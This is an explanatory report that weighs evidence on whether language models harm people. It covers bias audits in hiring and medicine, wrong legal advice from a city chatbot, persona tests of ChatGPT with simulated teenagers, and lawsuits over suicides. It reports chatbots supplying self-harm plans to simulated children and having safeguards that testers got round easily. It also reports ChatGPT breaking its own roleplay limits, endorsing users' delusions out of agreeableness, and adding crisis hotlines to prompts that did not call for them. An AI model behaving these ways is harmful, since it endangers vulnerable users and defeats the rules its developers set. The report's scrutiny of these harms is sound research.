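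In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models from different generations on 24,024 pairs of profiles matched to real US job postings. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference, 510 pairs or 2.12 percentage points, is larger than the 1.6-point gap that a large field experiment found among human recruiters at Fortune 500 companies.

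Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and the other four showed no clear gap between Black- and white-sounding names. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first overcorrected the bias and then reduced it. They did not test that explanation, and a single model from 2023 is weak evidence for a trend. A reversed gap would also do harm, because white or male applicants would get fewer interviews.

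Studies from 2024 often reported larger problems. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which rank CVs by their similarity to a job description rather than generating text. The models favoured White-associated names in 85 percent of tests and female-associated names in only 11 percent. Gaebler and colleagues studied applications for teaching jobs and found moderate gaps, which Vohra and Ravikiran classify as favouring women and minorities.

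Hofmann and colleagues (2024) varied dialect rather than names. The models they tested matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English, and more often convicted them and sentenced them to death in hypothetical trials. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their null result for names may not apply to dialect. A model could pass every name test described here and still rate a cover letter lower because of its author's dialect.

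Developers' own tests did little to fill such gaps. In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten self-audits by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, which contained 23 evaluations of bias and discrimination. Seventeen assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke biased output or started from openly harmful material such as hate speech. Only Anthropic tested decisions about people, and it did so in hypothetical scenarios. Most of the evaluations didn't cover more ordinary cases, such as a recruiter with no bad intentions who pastes in a CV.

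### Health care: what the models recommend

Some care services already use language models to summarise case notes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made copies with the gender swapped and had models summarise both versions. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure. Those by Google's Gemma described men's physical and mental health problems more, and more directly, and played down women's needs more often.

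A care manager who relied on such a summary might give a woman less help than she needs, but Rickman compared only the texts and did not study the care people received. Both models date from 2024, and Google has since released newer versions of Gemma.

Pain treatment is a natural place to look for bias because doctors have a record of treating pain unequally. In one emergency-department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 pain cases, using either an explicit label or a name to vary the patient's race and sex. None of their 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and any differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale.

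The result for opioids is less certain. An initial study of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of answers, depending on the configuration. Some of that spread may come from differences in software and prompt format. Even so, a hospital that checked only for racial bias would miss a much larger source of unequal treatment between its patients and those at a hospital using a different model.

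Other medical audits do find differences between patient groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises one by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the description of the patient but not the clinical details. The models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. If doctors followed this advice, some patients would miss a useful scan and others would undergo procedures they didn't need.

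Statistical significance can also make a tiny gap look important. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* examined 25,380 recommendations that three models, including GPT-5.4, made from 705 dental X-rays. Adding a race or sex label changed some of each model's recommendations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, rated the prognosis worse for Black patients and better for Asian patients than for white patients. The effects remained statistically significant after correction, but the largest was less than 6 percent of the width of one category on the rating scale, which would rarely change a patient's treatment.

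Some triage audits report much larger effects. In an earlier study by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of answers across five models. The lower figure is within the noise floor that other researchers have measured, but the upper figure is well above it. Young and Matthews also cite an audit that used patients' actual outcomes to judge whether changing their priority would have been harmful. Mentions of homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history led to harmful changes, but race, language and insurance status did not.

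An audit that uses outcomes comes closer to measuring injury, but it still relies on past cases. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* based its bias test on 205 emergency cases and describes its evaluation as early-stage and pre-clinical. None of these medical audits shows that a patient received worse care because of a model.

### Why the results differ

The age of the models tested explains part of the disagreement. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review from early 2025, found that 15 of 16 studies of gender bias detected it, but many of those studies tested GPT-3.5 or older models.

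Who loses can also depend on the task and on how much detail the prompt includes. In one study that Vohra and Ravikiran cite, the same models favoured some groups when comparing candidates side by side but penalised those groups when setting salaries for one candidate at a time. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

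Measured bias can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group produced bias of different sizes, and sometimes in opposite directions. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that assertive wording in a job advertisement lowered the scores that six freely downloadable models gave to women, and that coded exclusionary wording lowered the scores of non-white candidates. When they removed parts of the prompt, they found that the explicit demographic label was the main cause of these effects. This may be why the effects are much larger than those in audits that use names alone.

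Models can also recognise when they are being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to say in their own words what an obvious comparison of names was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. The models also ranked the candidates equal every time, but they gave the same ties when the CVs differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore drew their ranking results from lists in which the candidates' qualifications varied as well.

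In those lists, being first alone gained a candidate 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect measured. In medicine, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found that the number of significant race and sex differences changed with the prompting method, while diagnostic accuracy did not. An employer or hospital can't rely on someone else's audit of the same model unless that audit used the same prompt and answer format.

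### Invented words and wrong legal advice

Paired tests can't detect an error that affects everyone equally. Medical transcription is a serious example, because patients rarely see the notes. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, had invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of the recordings they tested. About 38 percent of these inventions contained something harmful, such as violence the speaker never mentioned. The recordings were of people with and without a language disorder, not of medical consultations.

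Later that year the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla that deleted the original audio. Without the recording, a patient can't check a disputed note against what was said, and an auditor can't count the errors. The 1 percent figure measures invented text rather than injuries to patients, and it should not be applied to current products because OpenAI released newer transcription models in 2025.

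In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that New York City's official chatbot for businesses had told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of workers' tips. Both are illegal. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

Most of the people at risk had not used the chatbot themselves. A landlord who believed its answer might turn away a tenant, who would not know that a chatbot was involved. The Markup's test questions showed that the advice was wrong, but finding a tenant who was harmed would require the chatbot's logs and the landlord's account of why he refused.

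### What would show that someone lost out

Unlike CV audits, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real applications, about 4 million of them to 156 employers. The screening firm pymetrics assessed them all between 2018 and 2022 by scoring how applicants played online games. The firm recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

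However, US guidelines apply that rule to each job separately, and 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data on Black applicants failed it. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Yet an audit funded by pymetrics had found that the seven models it inspected were constrained during training to avoid such gaps. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them.

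Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection. That is reasonable when a position attracts 2,404 applications on average and recruiters can't read them all, but the data do not show whom the employers hired. About 60 percent of applicants did not report their race, which adds uncertainty. The tool scored games, not text, so its results can't be transferred to chatbots that read CVs.

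Applicants may struggle to prove that an AI system assessed them. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. In May 2025, he met the "low bar" for a collective age-discrimination claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court in November 2026 to break up the group of applicants suing it. Workday argues that for most members there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. It adds that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The court is due to hear these arguments in March 2027. The defendant's arguments don't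 show that the software was fair, but they do show that claimants need records of which AI features an employer had switched on and whether those features scored or screened them.

To find out whether a system costs people jobs, an auditor would need:

- a log of which applications the system scored, with the score and the model version;
- applicants' race, sex and age, stored separately from the hiring file;
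- each recruiter's decision, and who got the job and at what pay;
- comparable applications that the system did not screen.

The recruiters' decisions matter because they may follow or overrule the software. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations changed reviewers' choices, so human review does not guarantee fairness. The unscreened applications show what would have happened without the system. A slightly biased model could even reduce the number of people who lose out if human recruiters are more biased than the model.

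The auditor would also need a lot of data, because a gap at the first stage of hiring shrinks in percentage points by the last. Suppose the system in the invented example advances 48 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B, and employers hire one in ten of those it advances. The hiring rates are then 4.8 and 4.5 percent. The auditor would need about 77,000 applicants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Few employers have that many applicants, but a large vendor does.

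Randomised trials are feasible in real recruitment. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments that compared finalists chosen using information from an AI interview to finalists chosen from their CVs. The first group's pass rate in the final interview was about 20 percentage points higher. With enough applicants of known race and sex, the same design could show which groups gain or lose.

A local authority could run a similar trial by giving some care managers a generated summary and others the full notes, then comparing the hours of care they award to men and women with similar needs. A city with a public chatbot could ask people who file a housing or wage complaint whether the landlord or employer had relied on the chatbot's advice, and check their answers against its logs.

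## Do chatbots give dangerous answers to vulnerable users?

When a depressed teenager asks a chatbot about self-harm, the person at risk is the user rather than a third party such as a job applicant. Auditors can't ask children in crisis to test products, so they pose as invented users. In one such test in 2025, just over half of ChatGPT's answers contained something dangerous. In a larger test in autumn 2026, ChatGPT mostly refused to help with self-harm or disordered eating but often failed to point the user to professional help. A campaign group that tested it again that year still rated 41 percent of its answers as harmful. The testers chose the prompts, so these results don't show how often real teenagers get such answers.

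### How a persona test works

In a persona test, researchers talk to a chatbot as an invented user and score its replies. The invented user matters because the risk of an answer depends on who reads it, as Kempermann and colleagues found. *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the persona tests run by Common Sense Media, a US advocacy organisation that reviews technology for families. Its testers play teenagers who range from curious to vulnerable to provocative. Where possible, they use accounts registered to a child, because a company's protections for under-18s may depend on the age on the account.

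The testers can then follow a fixed script or converse freely. A script lets them repeat the test on a later version of the product. A free conversation is harder to repeat but more realistic, because real users react to what the chatbot tells them. The length of the conversation also matters, since a chatbot that handles the first message well may do worse an hour later, and an alert to parents may take time to arrive.

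The scoring rule can change an audit's result as much as the chatbot's behaviour does. The auditor has to decide whether a reply fails if it urges the user to call a crisis line but then supplies the dangerous information anyway, and whether a reply fails if it contains nothing dangerous but doesn't mention any source of help.

Finally, the auditor chooses between the consumer app and the API. A program can send the same prompt to the API hundreds of times, which makes it easy to estimate how often that prompt gets a dangerous answer. But the API has no registered birth date or linked parent, so the auditor can't use it to test whether protections tied to a child's account work.

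### "Fake Friend": 638 harmful answers out of 1,200

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025, used three 13-year-old personas. Bridget was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each, drawing on earlier research and, for Bridget, on known self-harm forums.

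The researchers first used the prompts in the ChatGPT app, on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds in the United States. Each conversation lasted up to two hours, and the researchers followed up ChatGPT's suggestions. ChatGPT gave the account registered to Bridget advice about self-harm within two minutes of registration and a suicide plan after 65 minutes. It sometimes refused, but the researchers found its refusals easy to get round.

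The headline figure comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times and labelled the 1,200 answers by hand. They counted 638 answers, or 53 percent, as harmful. In the app conversations, "harmful" had meant that an answer could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. The 53 percent therefore applies to the API, not to a 13-year-old's account in the app. The app conversations show that such accounts could receive dangerous answers, but three accounts are too few to estimate how often.

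O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, reported for the Associated Press that ChatGPT did not seem to factor in the birth date on the account that asked about alcohol.

The figure is also less precise than it would be with 1,200 independent answers. If the correlation were 0.3, as assumed earlier for the benefit-appeal chatbot, the answers would be equivalent to about 179 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points rather than 3. Even this wider margin applies only to prompts like these 60, which the researchers wrote to explore dangerous subjects.

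Of the 638 harmful answers, 297 (47 percent) also suggested a follow-up. Education Week (2025) reported that all of these follow-ups encouraged further harmful behaviour, but *Fake Friend* makes that claim about only some of them.

O'Brien and Ortutay reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity and often gave a crisis line, but then provided detailed, personalised plans. OpenAI did not directly address the findings. It said that conversations can start harmless and turn to more sensitive topics, and it told CBS News that it was developing tools to better detect distress.

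### "Safety Not Found": why 41 percent can't be compared with 53

In November 2026 the same group published a second test, *Safety Not Found*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), a summary of the group's press release, 41 percent of ChatGPT's answers to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82 percent when the testers used simple techniques to get round the chatbot's safeguards. ChatGPT also almost never notified parents when the simulated child appeared to be in crisis.

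*Fake Friend* appears in the summary as the work of the "Center for Countering Digital Harm". The group still used the name "Center for Countering Digital Hate" on its website in September 2026, when it published *We will not be silenced* (2026). It may have changed its name that autumn, but one outlet's wording is weak evidence of that.

The 12-point difference between the two rates, measured 15 months apart, isn't a reliable measure of improvement. The 53 percent came from testing a model called GPT-4o through the API, whereas testing parental alerts requires consumer accounts linked to a parent. The summary of the second test omits the model, interface, number of answers and scoring rule. ChatGPT could have improved by much more than 12 points if the second test used harder prompts or stricter scoring, or not at all if the prompts were easier.

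Repeating the study with the same design would still leave some doubt, because with 60 new prompts, 20 runs each and the same correlation of 0.3, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points, only slightly less than the apparent fall. Reusing the old prompts would give a more precise comparison. *Fake Friend* lists its prompts in an appendix, so another auditor could run them on a current model and have people score both sets of answers without knowing which was which.

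### Common Sense Media: fewer dangerous answers, too few referrals

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features that it switches on for accounts known or suspected to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published that October, treated the launch as a natural experiment. Testers had already run a full set of prompts on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. They repeated the set between 25 August and 28 September, and sent more than 4,000 prompts in total.

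ChatGPT did fairly well on what *Fake Friend* had mainly measured. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm, plans for restricting food or help with hiding self-harm, and it refused explicit sexual roleplay. Clinical reviewers judged much of what it wrote in crisis conversations to be sound.

It did worse at getting the user to someone who could help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers then recorded what each reply offered, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent:

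| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The organisation's headline, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, is based on the 74 percent referral rate after the launch. The rate was only slightly higher before the launch, at 77 percent. The drop amounts to about six prompts and would be significant under McNemar's test only if hardly any other prompts had changed result between the two rounds.

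The fall in hotline mentions is harder to attribute to chance, and it was concentrated in a few topics. Among replies to prompts about depression, the share that named a hotline fell from 63 to 3 percent. For psychosis it fell from 64 to 32 percent, and for suicide and self-harm from 88 to 77 percent. For substance use, however, it rose from 4 to 58 percent. Changes that large suggest OpenAI altered the product, but the test can't show whether the teen mode was responsible. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the underlying model may also have changed between July and September.

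The headline also depends on what counts as a referral. A reply that urged the teenager to tell a parent but named no professional, hotline or medical service counted as a miss. After the launch, 94 percent of replies recommended involving a trusted adult. Telling a parent may be the most useful advice for a child whose parent is supportive, but it could be useless or harmful for Amara, one of Common Sense Media's personas, who is 14, suicidal and living with an abusive father.

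A chatbot can also refer people to crisis resources too readily. The psychiatrists thought that none of the 30 prompts about ADHD called for one, but ChatGPT gave one in reply to 27 of them. Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who see hotlines too often will stop reading them. An audit that measured only missed referrals would give a good score to a chatbot that added a hotline to every message.

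After the launch, ChatGPT's replies were about half as long but harder to read. On matched prompts, the average reading level rose from about eighth grade (age 13 to 14) to nearly tenth. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a crisis prompt contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the user felt faint. Afterwards, only 13 percent did. *Fake Friend* had criticised ChatGPT for suggesting follow-ups on harmful topics. If the developer responded by removing all follow-ups, that would have removed the safety checks too.

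### What the overall rating means

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. The rating combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. A product that could cause "severe" harm can avoid the worst rating only if that harm is "unlikely". Common Sense Media expects a chatbot to detect at least 95 percent of clear disclosures of a crisis. ChatGPT fell short in three categories: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania.

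A strict standard makes sense when one missed disclosure could lead to a death, but a parent can learn little from the label about whether the product has improved. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) had already given chatbots including ChatGPT and Claude the same rating for mental-health support for teenagers, even though they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide.

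### The dispute over parental alerts

OpenAI offers to notify a linked parent when its systems detect that a teenager may be in serious danger. In October 2025, Common Sense Media found that these alerts often arrived more than 24 hours late. For the 2026 test, it set up more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent. Testers posed as four teenagers, including Amara, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All four talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert.

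OpenAI replied that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it updated a help page to say so. Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and some for longer. It stood by its interpretation but did not say how many accounts were in each group. The lack of alerts on newly linked accounts is weak evidence of how ChatGPT judges a crisis, but it shows that a family could be without alerts for the first few hours and not know it.

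The main test ran for weeks and produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on those topics. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations more than on how serious any one message is. That is possible, but accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks, so the linking delay could explain part of the pattern. To separate the two explanations, testers could link new accounts and wait a day before mentioning a crisis.

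*Safety Not Found* also reports that alerts almost never came, but the same objection may apply if the testers linked their accounts just before the conversations. Common Sense Media reports that some mental-health apps for teenagers do much better. In its tests of those apps, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

### OpenAI's other replies

Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that OpenAI welcomed independent evaluation but did not believe the test reflected how its safeguards work in practice. The company said its own larger-scale data showed an increase in the hotline resources displayed to under-18 users during the period. That increase doesn't necessarily contradict the test, because if more teenagers talked about a crisis, ChatGPT could display more hotlines in total while naming one in a smaller share of the conversations that called for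 it. Settling the matter would require comparing that share before and after the launch. According to Common Sense Media, OpenAI has not published safety data for each feature that outsiders could use to check its claims.

The two sides also disagree about age prediction. Testers opened accounts as 19-year-olds, wrote about puberty and middle school, and said they were 13. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, and ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even though its replies acknowledged their age. OpenAI told Fried that the system is designed to use several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some added protections in the meantime. The test therefore shows that a user who says they are 13 can go a week without the full protections, but it was too short to show that the system fails.

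Some of the dispute is about what OpenAI had promised. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode, but teenagers can easily leave that mode. Common Sense Media counts this as a failure, while OpenAI says it is intentional. Common Sense Media judged the feature by what parents would probably assume rather than by what OpenAI's help page says.

The finding on violent roleplay is harder for OpenAI to dismiss because the company's own rules for under-18 users prohibit first-person violent roleplay, even if it isn't graphic. Testers found that ChatGPT sometimes stated a limit and then played out the scene anyway.

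### Which objections the newer tests answer

Critics can object that scripted prompts produce the result the tester is looking for. All 60 of the prompts in *Fake Friend* concerned self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse, so its 53 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. Common Sense Media partly meets this objection. Its test plans draw on experts and on examples of real conversations between children, and it discovered the unnecessary referrals for ADHD because 189 of its 390 mental-health prompts did not call for a crisis resource. But the testers still chose the mix of prompts, and real teenagers may raise these subjects in other ways.

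The scorers' independence is another concern. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for regulation, scored the answers itself, and it says its research is helping a lawsuit by the state of Oregon. The Associated Press provided a useful outside check by reading the conversations, but it reviewed a few hours of chat and did not rescore the 1,200 answers.

Common Sense Media has more safeguards against its own bias. The psychiatrists decided which prompts warranted a crisis resource before anyone saw the answers, at least three experts reviewed the quality of each prompt's responses, and OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors. But Common Sense Media is an advocacy group too, and its testing institute takes money from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates. It also did not calculate how often its scorers agreed. Agreement between scorers matters little for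 whether a reply names a hotline, which anyone can check, but it matters more for whether a reply sounds too much like a friend.

A single label of "harmful" also leaves out any good advice in the same answer. *Fake Friend* recorded warnings separately but didn't count them in its headline figure. That is reasonable for instructions that could kill someone, because a warning doesn't make them safe to give to a suicidal child, but less reasonable for milder advice, where a warning might change what the reader does. Common Sense Media handles this problem best, because it reports the quality of the advice separately from referrals to hotlines, professionals and trusted adults. Its results show that ChatGPT's advice was often sound even when the referral was missing.

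None of these tests involved real users. An actor playing a suicidal 13-year-old keeps typing for an hour because the test requires it, whereas a real child might stop after the first refusal or might return every night for months. The tests show that chatbots can give dangerous answers, but not how many children receive them or whether anyone was injured or died as a result.

Both groups have asked for evidence that could narrow this gap. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) calls for laws requiring companies to publish data on harmful prompts and on how their safeguards perform in real use. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to give independent evaluators data and access to products before release. Clinicians could use a random sample of real conversations, with names removed, to estimate how often teenagers disclose a crisis and what share of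 the replies are dangerous or fail to offer help. They could also check whether the messages written for the invented teenagers resemble those of real ones.

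## What shows that chatbots have injured real people?

Persona tests record only the chatbot's answers, so evidence about what happened to real users comes from court cases, clinicians' reports, company figures, surveys and randomised trials. Some transcripts show chatbots replying to suicidal or delusional users in ways that could plausibly have made things worse. But nobody has measured how often chatbots cause serious injury, or whether they prevent more of it than they cause. The randomised trials have produced conflicting results on whether chatbots make people lonelier, and they are far too small to detect an effect on suicide.

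### What the lawsuits have put on record

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the family's testimony to the US Senate. According to that testimony, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him he chose to show, while it had seen everything and was "still your friend". OpenAI denied causing his death and said in its reply to the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

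Many others have sued since, and on 1 December 2026 Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, described families still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. One of the plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide. Habib told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. He believes ChatGPT convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The count shows that the theme recurred, but not who raised it or how it affected Mathias.

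In the best-known case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with her and several other families. The case did not reach a verdict, and the settlement leaves open whether the chatbot caused his death.

The lawsuits also allege harms other than suicide. In a suit reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five new private complaints in one October week, alongside suits by eight states. A complaint gives only one side's account, and the lawyers who write it choose which messages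 to quote.

### Why case counts do not give a rate

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and that they die by suicide at a rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the US rate. Even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, the expected number of deaths would be:

100,000,000 × 14 / 100,000 = 14,000 a year

If all of them used the chatbot every week, about 270 would die in an average week, nearly all within seven days of using it. Some would have told it about their despair. Lawyers and journalists could therefore find many distressing final conversations even if the chatbot were harmless.

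If the chatbot raised or lowered the risk by 5 percent, there would be 700 more or 700 fewer deaths a year. Thirty-three lawsuits, not all of them about deaths, are compatible with an increase or a decrease. The background rate among users is also uncertain, because people in distress may be more likely to use a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which between 24 and 48.7 percent of users had turned to one for their mental health.

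News coverage skews these counts, as it does incident databases. Chung et al. (2026) reviewed media reports of psychiatric harm, which the team described in Stuff (2026) as 71 articles about 36 crises. The reports concentrated on the most severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people, and the news rarely covers cases where a chatbot helped, such as by persuading someone to call a friend.

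### Why the sum does not clear a chatbot in a particular case

The 14,000 deaths are an expected total for a population, and that total can't be used to determine what caused any one death. Similarly, thousands of people die in road accidents every year whether or not a manufacturer sells a car with bad brakes. To find out whether the brakes failed in a particular crash, investigators examine the car involved.

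Investigators can examine a transcript in a similar way. It records what the user and the chatbot each wrote, and when. It can show which of them first mentioned suicide, whether the chatbot encouraged the user to tell a parent or keep the matter secret, and whether the chatbot's replies changed over the months. Investigators can also compare the transcript with medical records and messages to friends, which may show that the user's despair began long before the first conversation.

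No transcript can show what the person would have done without the chatbot, but civil courts generally decide only what is more likely than not. The epilepsy case may be easier to judge than a suicide because each step is physical and can be checked: whether ChatGPT supplied the schedule, whether the woman followed it, and whether the reduced dose explains her death.

### Reports of delusion

Journalists and some clinicians use "AI psychosis" for delusions that develop or worsen during long exchanges with a chatbot. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 survey reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots. Coders judged that 102 of them described delusions, most often a belief that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 reports, 57 percent mentioned social isolation, 33 percent the breakdown of a relationship and 17 percent the loss of a job.

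These are percentages of people with a harm to report, so they can't be applied to chatbot users in general. The order of events is also uncertain. A person who is becoming psychotic may withdraw from friends, lose a job and spend whole nights with a chatbot, all because of the same illness.

Patient records do not depend on volunteers. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of thousands of them, published in a psychiatric journal. The analysis found cases where chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or worsened eating disorders. The records are still incomplete evidence, because a chatbot appears in them only if the patient or a relative brought it up, and the cause given is the clinician's opinion. The New York Times also questioned more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's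 Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises their experiences as overwhelmingly negative. These accounts have the same limits as the records, and therapists mainly meet people who are already unwell.

Press reports sometimes make the evidence sound stronger than it is. In October 2026, the news site Futurism published *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), an article about a new paper. The article's headline included the claim that chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms". The paper, *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), synthesizes existing literature and contains no new data. It lists self-harm and worsening symptoms among reported outcomes, but argues that chatbots amplify existing vulnerabilities and do not directly cause mental illness.

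That distinction excuses the companies less than it may seem to. If a vulnerable man would have stayed out of hospital without the chatbot, the chatbot contributed to his injury, even though someone else could have had the same conversation unharmed.

Maurich Novelli and colleagues also propose a mechanism by which chatbots reinforce delusions. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so a chatbot may endorse a false belief instead of questioning it. The user then trusts the chatbot more and returns with a stronger version of the belief. Novelli and colleagues cite an analysis of real chat logs from people who had experienced delusional thinking. The users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, whereas its influence on them lasted longer. Over long conversations, delusions persisted mainly because the chatbot stayed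 consistent with its own earlier statements. Chat logs are better evidence of how a delusion grew than people's memories are. But everyone in the analysis had become delusional, so it can't show how often similar conversations end harmlessly.

### What OpenAI's figures can establish

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. The same person can appear in many weeks, so multiplying these figures by 52 would not give a yearly total.

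These figures show that very large numbers of people in crisis use ChatGPT. They aren't evidence that ChatGPT caused the crises, just as a helpline's call volume isn't evidence that the helpline caused its callers' crises. But the quality of the replies matters a great deal, because even a small failure rate would affect thousands of people a week.

A company's own counts also miss harms it doesn't look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's investigators at first searched conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that now reads such conversations but cannot keep up with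 the millions of messages it has to search. This is evidence of a weak safeguard, and it suggests that OpenAI holds many conversations nobody has examined that could help show whether chatbots have injured people.

### What users report

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that, in a survey of 3,466 US adolescents, 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0 percent said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. The rates were higher among younger adolescents. These figures measure exposure as teenagers remember and interpret it. Researchers could check them by asking some respondents to share the conversations they had in mind.

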